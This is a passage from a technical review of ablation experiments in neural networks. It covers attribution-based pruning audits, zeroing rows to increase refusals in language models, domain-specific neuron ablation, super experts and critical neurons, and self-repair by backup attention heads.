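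Three of the rankings are based on size and use no gradients: the size of a row's weights, its average activation, and Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input. Two are attribution scores, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. One averages the ranks from those two, and one is random. For each ranking, the experimenters removed rows in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first. If the ranking is good, the first order should do little damage and the second should do great damage.

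The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of its rows removed. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. The stability column compares the scores from 8 text samples with those from 128.

| Ranking | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight size | uses no text | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
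| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of both ranks | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Removing the rows that Wanda ranks as least important makes the model worse than one that gives every token equal probability. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, such a model would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Wanda's ranking is almost exactly the same with 8 samples as with 128, so it is reproducible even though it is wrong about which rows can be removed with little harm. This result doesn't discredit Wanda in its usual role, because it was designed for single weights and the audit had to adapt it to whole rows.

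The audit summarises each ranking by subtracting the third column's perplexity from the fourth's. This is a poor summary because the largest differences all come from models that no longer work. Average activation has a positive difference of about 791,000, which looks like success even though both removals destroyed the model. Contrary to the audit's argument, zeroing the same number of rows in both removals does not ensure that the subtraction cancels the general disruption of zeroing, which is greater for rows whose usual output is far from zero.

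The attribution scores are clearly better in the third column, which is more informative. But 30 per cent is a large share to remove. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67.1 per cent to 39.2 per cent with the averaged ranks and 38.3 per cent with integrated gradients. With relevance propagation it fell to 29.2 per cent, slightly below the 31.6 per cent left after random removal.

In a layer-matched control, the experimenters removed random rows, but as many from each layer as relevance propagation had chosen. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for the rows that relevance propagation had scored as dispensable. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 649 and 724. In both models, then, relevance propagation got its advantage in perplexity from choosing suitable layers, but its choice of dispensable rows within them was no better than chance. Integrated gradients did choose good rows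 within layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing its selection gave a perplexity of 98, compared with 1,301 for its layer-matched control.

The test measures which rows the model can do without, not whether a few rows are critical. Thirty per cent of the rows is about 413,000, and removing that many at random destroys the model, so the collapse after removing the top 30 per cent is unsurprising. Even the smallest removal in the audit, 5 per cent, took out about 69,000 rows. At that rate, removing the top rows did far more damage than removing random ones. Perplexity rose to 611,000 with relevance propagation and 653,000 with integrated gradients, compared with 101 for one group of random removals and 5,647 for another.

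But average activation was just as good at finding rows whose removal breaks the model. Removing its top-ranked rows gave a perplexity of 715,000. Removing its lowest 5 per cent gave 4,175, compared with 13.3 for integrated gradients, so in this model attribution scores were better than a simple measure of activity only at finding rows the model could do without.

### Two different sets of rows that install refusal

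The second half of the audit removes far fewer rows and targets a particular behaviour. The experimenters tried to make instruction-following versions of Llama and Qwen refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing rows. A successful edit had to raise refusals of harmful prompts without making the model refuse harmless ones or write incoherently.

They began with 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". An attribution score gave each row's contribution to this difference. They looked for rows that pushed towards compliance on harmful prompts but did so less on the harmless ones, and lowered the score of any row that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then zeroed the highest-scoring rows and tested the model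 on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones for each kind of harm.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows with the highest attribution scores raised refusals of prompts about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 per cent. The model refused at most 8 per cent of the matching harmless prompts, and perplexity rose by only two to four points. Zeroing the rows with the highest average activation did not induce refusal for any of the five kinds of harm.

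For relevance propagation, the experimenters then checked whether choosing the right layers was enough. They made three random selections of rows for each kind of harm, with the same number of rows per layer as the original edit.

| Kind of harm | Rows zeroed | Refusals, chosen rows | Refusals, layer-matched random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
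| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Three random selections are few, but the most successful of all fifteen reached only 38.6 per cent, so the chosen rows are unlikely to have done better by chance. The comparison slightly favours the chosen rows, because the experimenters used the refusal rate on the same test prompts to choose among 36 combinations of row count and penalty strength. Neighbouring combinations gave rates within about 10 to 20 points of the best, so this advantage can't explain gaps of 46 to 77 points.

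The audit calls the chosen rows specific because random rows from the same layers don't have the same effect, but the edits also affect harmless requests. On a harder collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from about 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. Edits for hate and crime lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by 22 to 34 points, from 51 per cent for the intact model. For medical and legal prompts, the experimenters had to zero so many rows that the model lost nearly all its ability in mathematics. The edits also rely on typical opening words, and the classifier that judged the answers may too. However, refusals also increased on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm, which suggests that the models learnt more than a few stock phrases.

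Selecting rows by either relevance propagation or integrated gradients installed refusal, but the two scores selected largely different rows. The audit measured the overlap between the top 1 per cent of rows from each score as the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap was between 3 and 6 per cent in all four models, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a random list. Each score's list therefore shared about 6 to 11 per cent of its rows with the other's. Neither score was generally better. Integrated gradients installed more refusal in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller models, and each score installed more in five of the ten comparisons on the two larger models.

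*Faithfulness to Refusal* therefore claims that its rows are sufficient and specific, but explicitly not that they are necessary. It warns that treating the top rows as the mechanism requires evidence of necessity, which the audit was not designed to collect. If someone had run only one of the two scores, the layer-matched test would have supported it just as well, with no sign that a mostly different set of rows could do the same.

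Either edit is enough to install refusal, so neither is necessary for it. The audit describes refusal as lying in a redundant subspace, but the redundancy here is in the ways to install it. Both edits remove rows that favour compliance. If the two sets of rows had been backups for each other, removing only one would have left the model compliant. Both sets were therefore necessary for the intact model to comply as it did, provided that zeroing worked by removing the rows' contribution and not by disrupting later layers. The few rows that the sets share may account for much of the effect, and zeroing only those rows, or only the rest, would test this.

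### Ablating one task's neurons during another task

Selecting neurons on one task and ablating them during another also makes the test more independent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, did this with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people. These domains come from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a different network in the human brain.

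Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each feed-forward neuron's score, a version of activation times gradient, estimates the effect of replacing its activation with the one from the other problem in the pair. For each task, the experimenters selected the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

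They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with the ones they have on that task's alternative problem. They left out the case where the two tasks are the same, because it "would trivially show an effect". The score estimates the effect of this replacement on that same task, so a drop there would show little more than that the estimate is roughly right. It also wouldn't show whether the neurons matter more to related tasks than to unrelated ones, which was the question. Excluding this case left 2,070 combinations of two different tasks.

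| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Over all combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning heavily influences the within-domain average because it accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If the four domains are weighted equally, the within-domain drop is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant.

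The neurons in the other-domain column are a better comparison than random neurons because they also scored in the top 0.1 per cent, but for a different kind of task. They mostly lie in the same middle and late layers, although some language neurons lie early. If high-scoring neurons simply had large activations or were in sensitive places, ablating them would hurt every task. In the models' outputs, ablating language neurons produced grammatical errors but mostly preserved the reasoning, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons did the reverse.

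Some tasks within a domain are similar, however. The formal tasks include addition with two numbers and with three, each in digits and in words, so some of the 380 combinations are close to the same-task case. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples. The experimenters did check that shared vocabulary doesn't account for all the overlap between neurons. They also found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

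The size of the effect depends strongly on what replaces the neurons' activations. Activations from the alternative problem remove the original information but also insert a signal for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this replacement lowered performance on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when the same neurons' activations were replaced with averages and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For physical reasoning, the three drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. With every replacement, the drop was larger in the neurons' own domain, so the misleading signal doesn't account for that difference. But the model still answers most questions correctly without these neurons' information. The neurons strongly influence the answer when they carry a false signal, but they are much less necessary than a drop of 32.9 points would suggest.

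Ablating more of the top-scoring neurons lowers accuracy further, but the effect is less specific to the domain. In the same model, with the four domains weighted equally, ablating the top 0.05 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The drop within the domain roughly tripled, while the drop outside it grew about fourteenfold.

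## Networks in which a few units dominate

Networks differ widely in how much they depend on a few units. A digit classifier with 200 neurons can lose its 40 highest-scoring ones and still recognise half the digits, while a language model with 70 billion parameters can stop producing sentences after losing three units. Training methods account for some of this difference. A few units can also dominate because everything the network does depends on them, in which case removing them reveals little about any particular behaviour.

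### Weight penalties and hubs

Dixit and colleagues trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. They trained ten with an L1 penalty, ten with an L2 penalty and ten with neither. Both penalties favour small weights. L1 penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many of them almost to zero, while L2 penalises the sum of their squares and mainly shrinks the largest.

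They then estimated each hidden neuron's Shapley score for accuracy, setting ablated neurons to zero. Removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the networks trained with a penalty, but those trained without one still got 50 per cent right. Removing the other 160 neurons instead did not change the accuracy of the networks trained with a penalty and slightly lowered that of the others.

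Each of these removals leaves exactly the neurons that the other takes out. In the networks with a penalty, the top 40 are therefore necessary as a set and also enough on their own, while the other 160 do nothing. In the networks without a penalty, the top 40 are almost enough, but the other 160 form a partial backup that can still recognise half the digits. The two kinds of network differ mainly in these low-scoring neurons.

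With an L1 penalty in particular, a few neurons became hubs that contributed to many digits. Without a penalty, contributions were more even, and some neurons helped with certain digits while harming others. The penalty also affected how well weight size worked as an attribution score. In networks without a penalty and with up to 50 hidden neurons, the size of a neuron's weights barely correlated with its Shapley score. With L1, the correlation was high whatever the number of neurons.

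To measure concentration, Dixit and colleagues propose an index of distributed computation. They square each neuron's score $\phi_i$, divide by the sum of the squares, and compute the entropy of the resulting shares as a fraction of its maximum:

$$p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}, \qquad D = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}.$$

$D$ is 0 if one neuron makes the whole contribution and 1 if all $N$ neurons contribute equally. If 40 neurons out of 200 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, $D$ is $\ln 40 / \ln 200$, or 0.70. If the same 40 neurons are in a layer of 50, $D$ is 0.94. Adding neurons that contribute nothing lowers $D$ even though the computation stays the same. In the digit classifiers, $D$ fell as the hidden layer grew, and it fell further with a penalty than without. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which is nearly a straight line.

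The index $D$ measures how evenly credit is spread, not robustness. It is 1 both when every neuron is indispensable and when any single neuron is enough, because all neurons have equal Shapley scores in both cases. Credit can also look concentrated merely because the measured output is saturated.

### Dropout

Dropout, another form of regularisation, works against concentration by switching off units at random during training, so that the network can't come to depend on any one of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their SqueezeNet classifier, switching off each filter with a probability of one half. It reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 per cent for the original.

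The new network's Shapley scores were closer to zero than the original's, as one would expect if more filters have backups. Ghorbani and Zou could remove almost half of its filters without harm by starting with the lowest-scoring ones. It also withstood the removal of high-scoring filters better than the original did, but removing the top 30 of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance.

Dropout almost never removes a particular group of 30 filters all at once during training. If each filter is off half of the time, independently of the others, all 30 are off together about once in a billion steps, since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion. On a typical step, about 15 of them are still active. A network trained with dropout can therefore keep working when a random half of its filters are removed, but still fail when a chosen 1 per cent are removed.

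### One expert in Mixtral

The expert whose removal lowered Mixtral's average accuracy by about 16 points is number 3 in layer 1, the second of 32 layers (both numbers count from zero). Dixit and colleagues found that it had a high score in all three domains they tested: arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing all seven other experts in its layer did not significantly lower performance. This is a stricter control than removing experts drawn at random from the layer, because it covers every alternative.

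They also ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which the intact model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly raised accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced it by 14 per cent, about as much as removing one top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero, but this result is less striking because 40 experts are 16 per cent of the total, and removing that many at random might also do great damage.

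Shapley scores don't show how an expert produces its effect, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They looked for the source of massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others (Sun and colleagues, 2024). In mixture-of-experts models, they traced these to a tiny number of "super experts" in the early layers, whose outputs contain extreme values. Mixtral has one, which they label layer 1, expert 3, so it is almost certainly the same expert. Its largest output value was 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert.

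Su and colleagues argue that massive activations matter because they create attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight goes to one where it has little effect. When Su and colleagues removed all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, the massive activations disappeared. They report that attention sinks collapse when super experts are removed.

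Removing Mixtral's super expert lowered average accuracy on nine tasks from 67.8 to 49.4 per cent. Removing random experts left it at 67.8 per cent, averaged over five runs. Without the super expert, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3 to 24.3 per cent, a much larger loss than Dixit and colleagues measured on the same problems. They used a compressed, instruction-tuned version of the model, which may account for some of the difference.

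Measuring only perplexity would have understated the damage when Su and colleagues removed ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 per cent, and its accuracy on a programming test fell from 63.4 per cent to zero. But its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, well short of the tenfold rise that Qin and colleagues require for critical neurons.

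### Collapse after three masks

Qin and colleagues applied their definition to 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the neurons by sensitivity to noise on a single 30-token passage and zeroed them cumulatively from the top of the ranking. Six of the models collapsed after three neurons were zeroed, while Qwen2.5-32B took 45, the most of any model. The number of neurons needed did not consistently increase with model size.

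The abstract describes the collapse of a 72-billion-parameter model alongside a rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that rise occurred in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000. The model still broke down completely, answering simple questions with strings of symbols.

In the main example, a 70-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of France. It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after one mask and 0.46 after two, and "Paris" was still the most likely token both times. After the third mask, the probability fell to 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

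This sequence can't show whether the third neuron was decisive by itself or only because the other two were already missing. Qin and colleagues answered this question for two smaller models by masking every subset of their four critical neurons.

| Critical neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
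| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Masking a single neuron hardly changed anything, and even with three masked, the fourth kept the model working. These measurements also allow exact Shapley scores to be calculated for the four neurons, with the rest of the model intact and performance measured by the logarithm of perplexity. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking all four raises perplexity by 4.95 orders of magnitude, and each neuron's score is about a quarter of that. Yet masking any one alone raises perplexity by at most 3 per cent. The four neurons behave much like the two in the invented network, where either one is enough.

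Judging by the table, the neurons in these two models are substitutes for one another, and none is critical alone. Qin and colleagues describe such neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but if that were true here, masking any one would disable all four.

### What the masks remove

Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projections of feed-forward blocks in the first or last few layers. The down-projection is the matrix that turns the activations of a block's hidden neurons into the vector the block adds to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues define a neuron only as a layer and an index. In the down-projection, the index most naturally refers to one entry of the output vector, to which every hidden neuron in the block contributes.

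If so, masking one "neuron" removes everything that thousands of ordinary neurons add to one dimension of the residual stream. In the 7-billion-parameter language model inside LLaVA, for example, 11,008 hidden neurons feed each of the 4,096 outputs. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 hidden feed-forward neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total, so "three out of a billion" greatly understates the size of the masks.

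The top-ranked neurons were unusual. In the three largest models, masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size or by gradient size did far less damage. In three small models, masking 1,000 neurons in the attention blocks or in the other feed-forward matrices didn't cause a comparable collapse either. A comparison with random outputs of the down-projection in the same layers is still missing.

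Qin and colleagues also say the critical neurons are not scale outliers, meaning units with far larger values than the rest. They repeated the masking in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and got almost the same perplexities. They found no infinite or undefined values, and removing the model's normalisation layers one at a time did not prevent the collapse.

These checks rule out rounding and overflow errors as the cause of the collapse, but they don't show that the neurons have ordinary values, because an activation a thousand times larger than its neighbours is just as large in 64-bit arithmetic. The sensitivity score is also biased towards large values. If noise changes an activation of 1,000 by 1 per cent, the neuron scores 10, while a neuron whose activation doubles from 1 to 2 scores 1. The reported change in normalisation values is exactly zero in every layer. Masks that destroy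 the output must change what later layers receive, so this measurement may have compared the fixed weights of the normalisation layers.

Another of their experiments suggests that size is what matters. Instead of zeroing the critical neurons, they multiplied the activations by a constant factor.

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
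| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of these neurons' activations does much less damage than setting them to zero. If the neurons carried detailed information about the text, reversed values should disrupt later layers at least as much as zeros. The result makes more sense if later layers depend on a large value in that place and less on its sign. One possible reason is the normalisation before each block, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. A huge value of either sign keeps all the other entries small after this division. Setting it to zero would make them much larger. Removing one normalisation layer at a time doesn't rule out this explanation, because the others remain.

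### The same pattern in a vision-language model

A vision-language model usually passes an image through a vision encoder and a connecting module to a language model, which writes the answer. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* tested two such models, each with 7 billion parameters, by asking them to describe pictures of ten kinds of object. In LLaVA, zeroing four outputs of the language model's down-projections was enough to cause collapse. The same four outputs, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32 (counting from zero), worked for all ten kinds of object. In InstructBLIP, collapse required zeroing between 1,000 and 14,400 outputs, depending on the object.

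The paper concludes that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but it scored the two models differently. It ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. InstructBLIP may also have a few neurons whose removal would break it, but which the second score ranked too low. In the language models that Qin and colleagues tested, a gradient ranking missed the critical neurons, but so did a ranking by activation size. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation size would be a simple way to check whether it has such neurons.

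Ablating the vision components instead left the descriptions fluent, but they no longer matched the pictures. Perplexity rose at most about fivefold. The mismatch required ablating 61 to 97 per cent of the connecting module or 17 to 30 per cent of the vision encoder in LLaVA, but only 0.3 to 1.6 per cent of the connecting module in InstructBLIP.

The vision components are therefore necessary for describing the picture but not for writing fluently. The experiment can't establish that the language model is necessary for writing but not for recognising what is in the picture. The paper interprets the language model's collapse as a failure of both comprehension and generation, but a model that can't write couldn't name the object in the picture even if its activations still encoded it. Testing this would require trying to predict the object from the damaged model's activations.

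### Super weights

A single parameter can also dominate a network. According to Qin and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2025) found individual weights in down-projections whose removal severely damages a language model. Yu and colleagues called these super weights and located them by looking for spikes in the activations.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model. But when the experimenters zeroed the largest weights in two models, none of their three measures changed. They conclude that size alone does not make a weight a super weight, and that the phenomenon depends on the pattern of extreme activations in each model family. They also note that the original tests covered few architectures.

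Large activations are not sufficient evidence either. Su and colleagues found experts in the final layers whose outputs also contain extreme values, but these experts matter less because they don't produce massive activations in the residual stream.

### Core computation or general support

Units whose loss breaks a model might perform the core computation that determines its output, or they might provide general support that every computation needs, such as a stable scale for the residual stream or a working attention sink. In the second case, the breakage doesn't explain how the model computes a particular output, just as cutting off a computer's power stops every program without explaining how any of them works.

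Much of the evidence suggests that these units support the network's processing in general rather than a particular behaviour. Qin and colleagues report the same critical neurons for different kinds of passages in five languages, as long as the passage had more than about ten tokens. Removing the neurons they found in one version of a model also broke versions with different later training. Su and colleagues found the same super experts whether they used web pages, mathematics problems or computer code. Removing these units damages everything the network does, whereas Inception-v3 kept its overall accuracy when its filters for zebras or carousels were removed.

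Qin and colleagues tested three large models on seven benchmarks, but the results all reflect the same failure, the loss of coherent text, so the seven benchmarks add less evidence than they seem to. All scores fell to exactly zero, even on a benchmark where guessing would give about 25 per cent. On the programming benchmark they counted whether the output contained recognisable code, and on one mathematics benchmark whether it contained signs of reasoning such as "first" or "therefore".

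The best evidence for a more specific effect is that damage differs between tasks. Su and colleagues emphasise mathematical reasoning, because GSM8K showed the largest percentage drop in all three models they tested on the nine tasks. But GSM8K requires a written answer, while the other tasks are multiple choice, so a model can't score far below chance on them. The last column of this table shows how much of its advantage over guessing Mixtral lost when its super expert was removed.

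| Task | Answers to choose from | Intact | Without the super expert | Percentage drop | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 57.3% | 24.3% | 58% | 58% |
| MMLU | 4 | 67.8% | 42.5% | 37% | 59% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 56.6% | 36.0% | 36% | 65% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 76.6% | 57.2% | 25% | 73% |
| PIQA | 2 | 82.5% | 73.1% | 11% | 29% |

When scores are corrected for guessing, the drop in mathematics no longer stands out, because the drop on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, is larger. The damage is still uneven, since the PIQA score fell by only 29 per cent, but some tasks can be easier to disrupt than others even if they all rely on the same units. A long chain of calculations, for example, fails if any step goes wrong. This may also be why DeepSeek-R1 failed at mathematics while its perplexity rose so little.

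Further experiments could distinguish the two readings more directly.

| Experiment | Expected if the units carry the content of a behaviour | Expected if they give general support |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the unit at one large constant, the same for every input | The behaviour still fails | The behaviour mostly returns |
| Exchange the unit's activations between two prompts with different answers | The answer changes accordingly | Little changes |
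| Ablate the unit, then restore the massive activation or the attention sink by hand | The behaviour still fails | The behaviour mostly returns |
| Weaken the unit only until the text is still fluent | One ability declines well before others | Many abilities decline together |

The experiment with a constant must insert it at the few tokens that serve as attention sinks, because super experts respond most strongly to those tokens. An average over all tokens, as in ordinary mean ablation, would be far too small there and could break the model even if the unit carried no information about the text. The scaling experiment on the two 70-billion-parameter models comes closest to this test, but it changed only the activations' size and sign and kept their variation from one text to another.

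## Redundancy, compensation and the size of unit to test

Removing one or more units that take part in a computation can leave the output almost unchanged for several reasons, which require different tests. Other units may already be doing the same job. Later layers may compensate for the removal by changing their own output, which is known as self-repair. If the experimenter removed several units at once, their effects may have opposite signs and cancel out.

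| Cause | What the remaining units do after the removal | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Active backups | Carry on as before | Remove the unit and its likely backups together, and compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects |
| Self-repair | Later units change their output | Repeat the removal while holding later units at their normal output |
| Cancellation | Need not change at all | Remove only the units whose effects have the same sign |

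The invented network in which either of two neurons is enough has active backups. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in each of two small Llama models appear to include them too. Removing neurons can also have an effect that doesn't show up in accuracy, when it shrinks the correct answer's lead without reversing it.

### Later layers that respond

Self-repair shows up as a gap between a unit's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the unit adds to a token's logit through the residual stream, with all other units held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit from removing the unit and letting the later layers recompute their outputs.

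In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablating layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In their examples, after they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the logit of the model's preferred token more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

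In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text and found self-repair, meaning that the rest of the network compensated for the missing head. For example, if a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

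Part of it came from the normalisation before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

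If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. More than half of the expected drop of 0.5 is therefore offset without any other unit responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

### Repair or released opposition

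Rushing and Nanda also describe how a neuron that opposes an earlier unit can look like self-repair. Suppose the early unit adds $x$ to a logit, and the later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early unit also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula gives $0.7x$ of self-repair. The ablation still correctly measures the early unit's net contribution to the intact model, which was $0.3x$. If a dormant backup had taken over instead, the ablation would have understated what the unit normally contributes.

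Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one they have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 later units, which were neurons and other directions in the weights. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would show no response at first and then a sudden rise. As the original signal weakened, 52 of the 68 supported the answer more or opposed it less.

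A straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that a unit opposed the answer beforehand, because a backup that starts at zero and grows steadily would also produce one. A unit that opposed the answer would start with a contribution below zero. The main example in each model did, but some other units had no measurable effect at the start. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

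Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the contributions to repair separately, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Retrieval heads copy the correct name from earlier in the text, and copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. Let $D$ be the direct contribution lost by ablating retrieval heads, and $H$ the actual fall in the correct name's lead over the wrong one. Then

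$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the experimenters ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which $R$ supplied 0.32 and $B$ supplied 0.51. This doesn't establish how much came from true backups, because $B$ may include other units that merely stopped opposing the answer.

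Repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, ending slightly above its original level, while the one with 12 billion lost 0.38. The smaller model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

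They then repeated the comparison on new prompts, holding selected later heads at their normal outputs. In the small model, an ablation that removed 0.80 logits of direct contribution raised the lead by 0.07 when those heads could respond and lowered it by 0.73 when they were held fixed. In the large model, an ablation that removed 0.85 logits lowered the lead by 0.58 when the heads could respond and by 1.02 when they were held fixed. The 1.02 drop exceeds the direct contribution removed, so holding heads fixed can also have effects further downstream. The study covers a single task with templated sentences, but it shows how the same kind of ablation can look harmless in one model and damaging in another even if the removed heads make equal direct contributions.

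### Finding dormant backups

In GPT-2 small, three heads normally copy the recipient's name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A dormant backup has no effect on the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that a score computed for each unit from its activation, gradient and single ablation effect in the intact network can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit. They therefore measure every other head's ablation effect with the three main heads in place and again with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In 94 per cent of pairs, this ranking placed a known backup above a head that wasn't a backup,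 compared with 60 per cent for ranking by single ablation and 50 per cent for guessing. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

The proof does not apply to Shapley scores because they include coalitions in which the main units are missing. In practice, such coalitions may have little weight, as the calculation for Inception-v3 showed. A more direct way to look for backups is to remove the main units and then repeat the ablations. This requires only two runs per candidate, but the experimenter must already know which units to remove.

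### Effects of opposite sign

Removing a larger group isn't always more informative. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied attention heads that help a model work out a task from examples in its prompt. Some of these heads (writers) support the correct label, and others (cancellers) oppose it. In one setting with a 410-million-parameter model, ablating the writers lowered the measured support for the correct label by 0.25 nats (natural-log units), and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together left that support almost unchanged.

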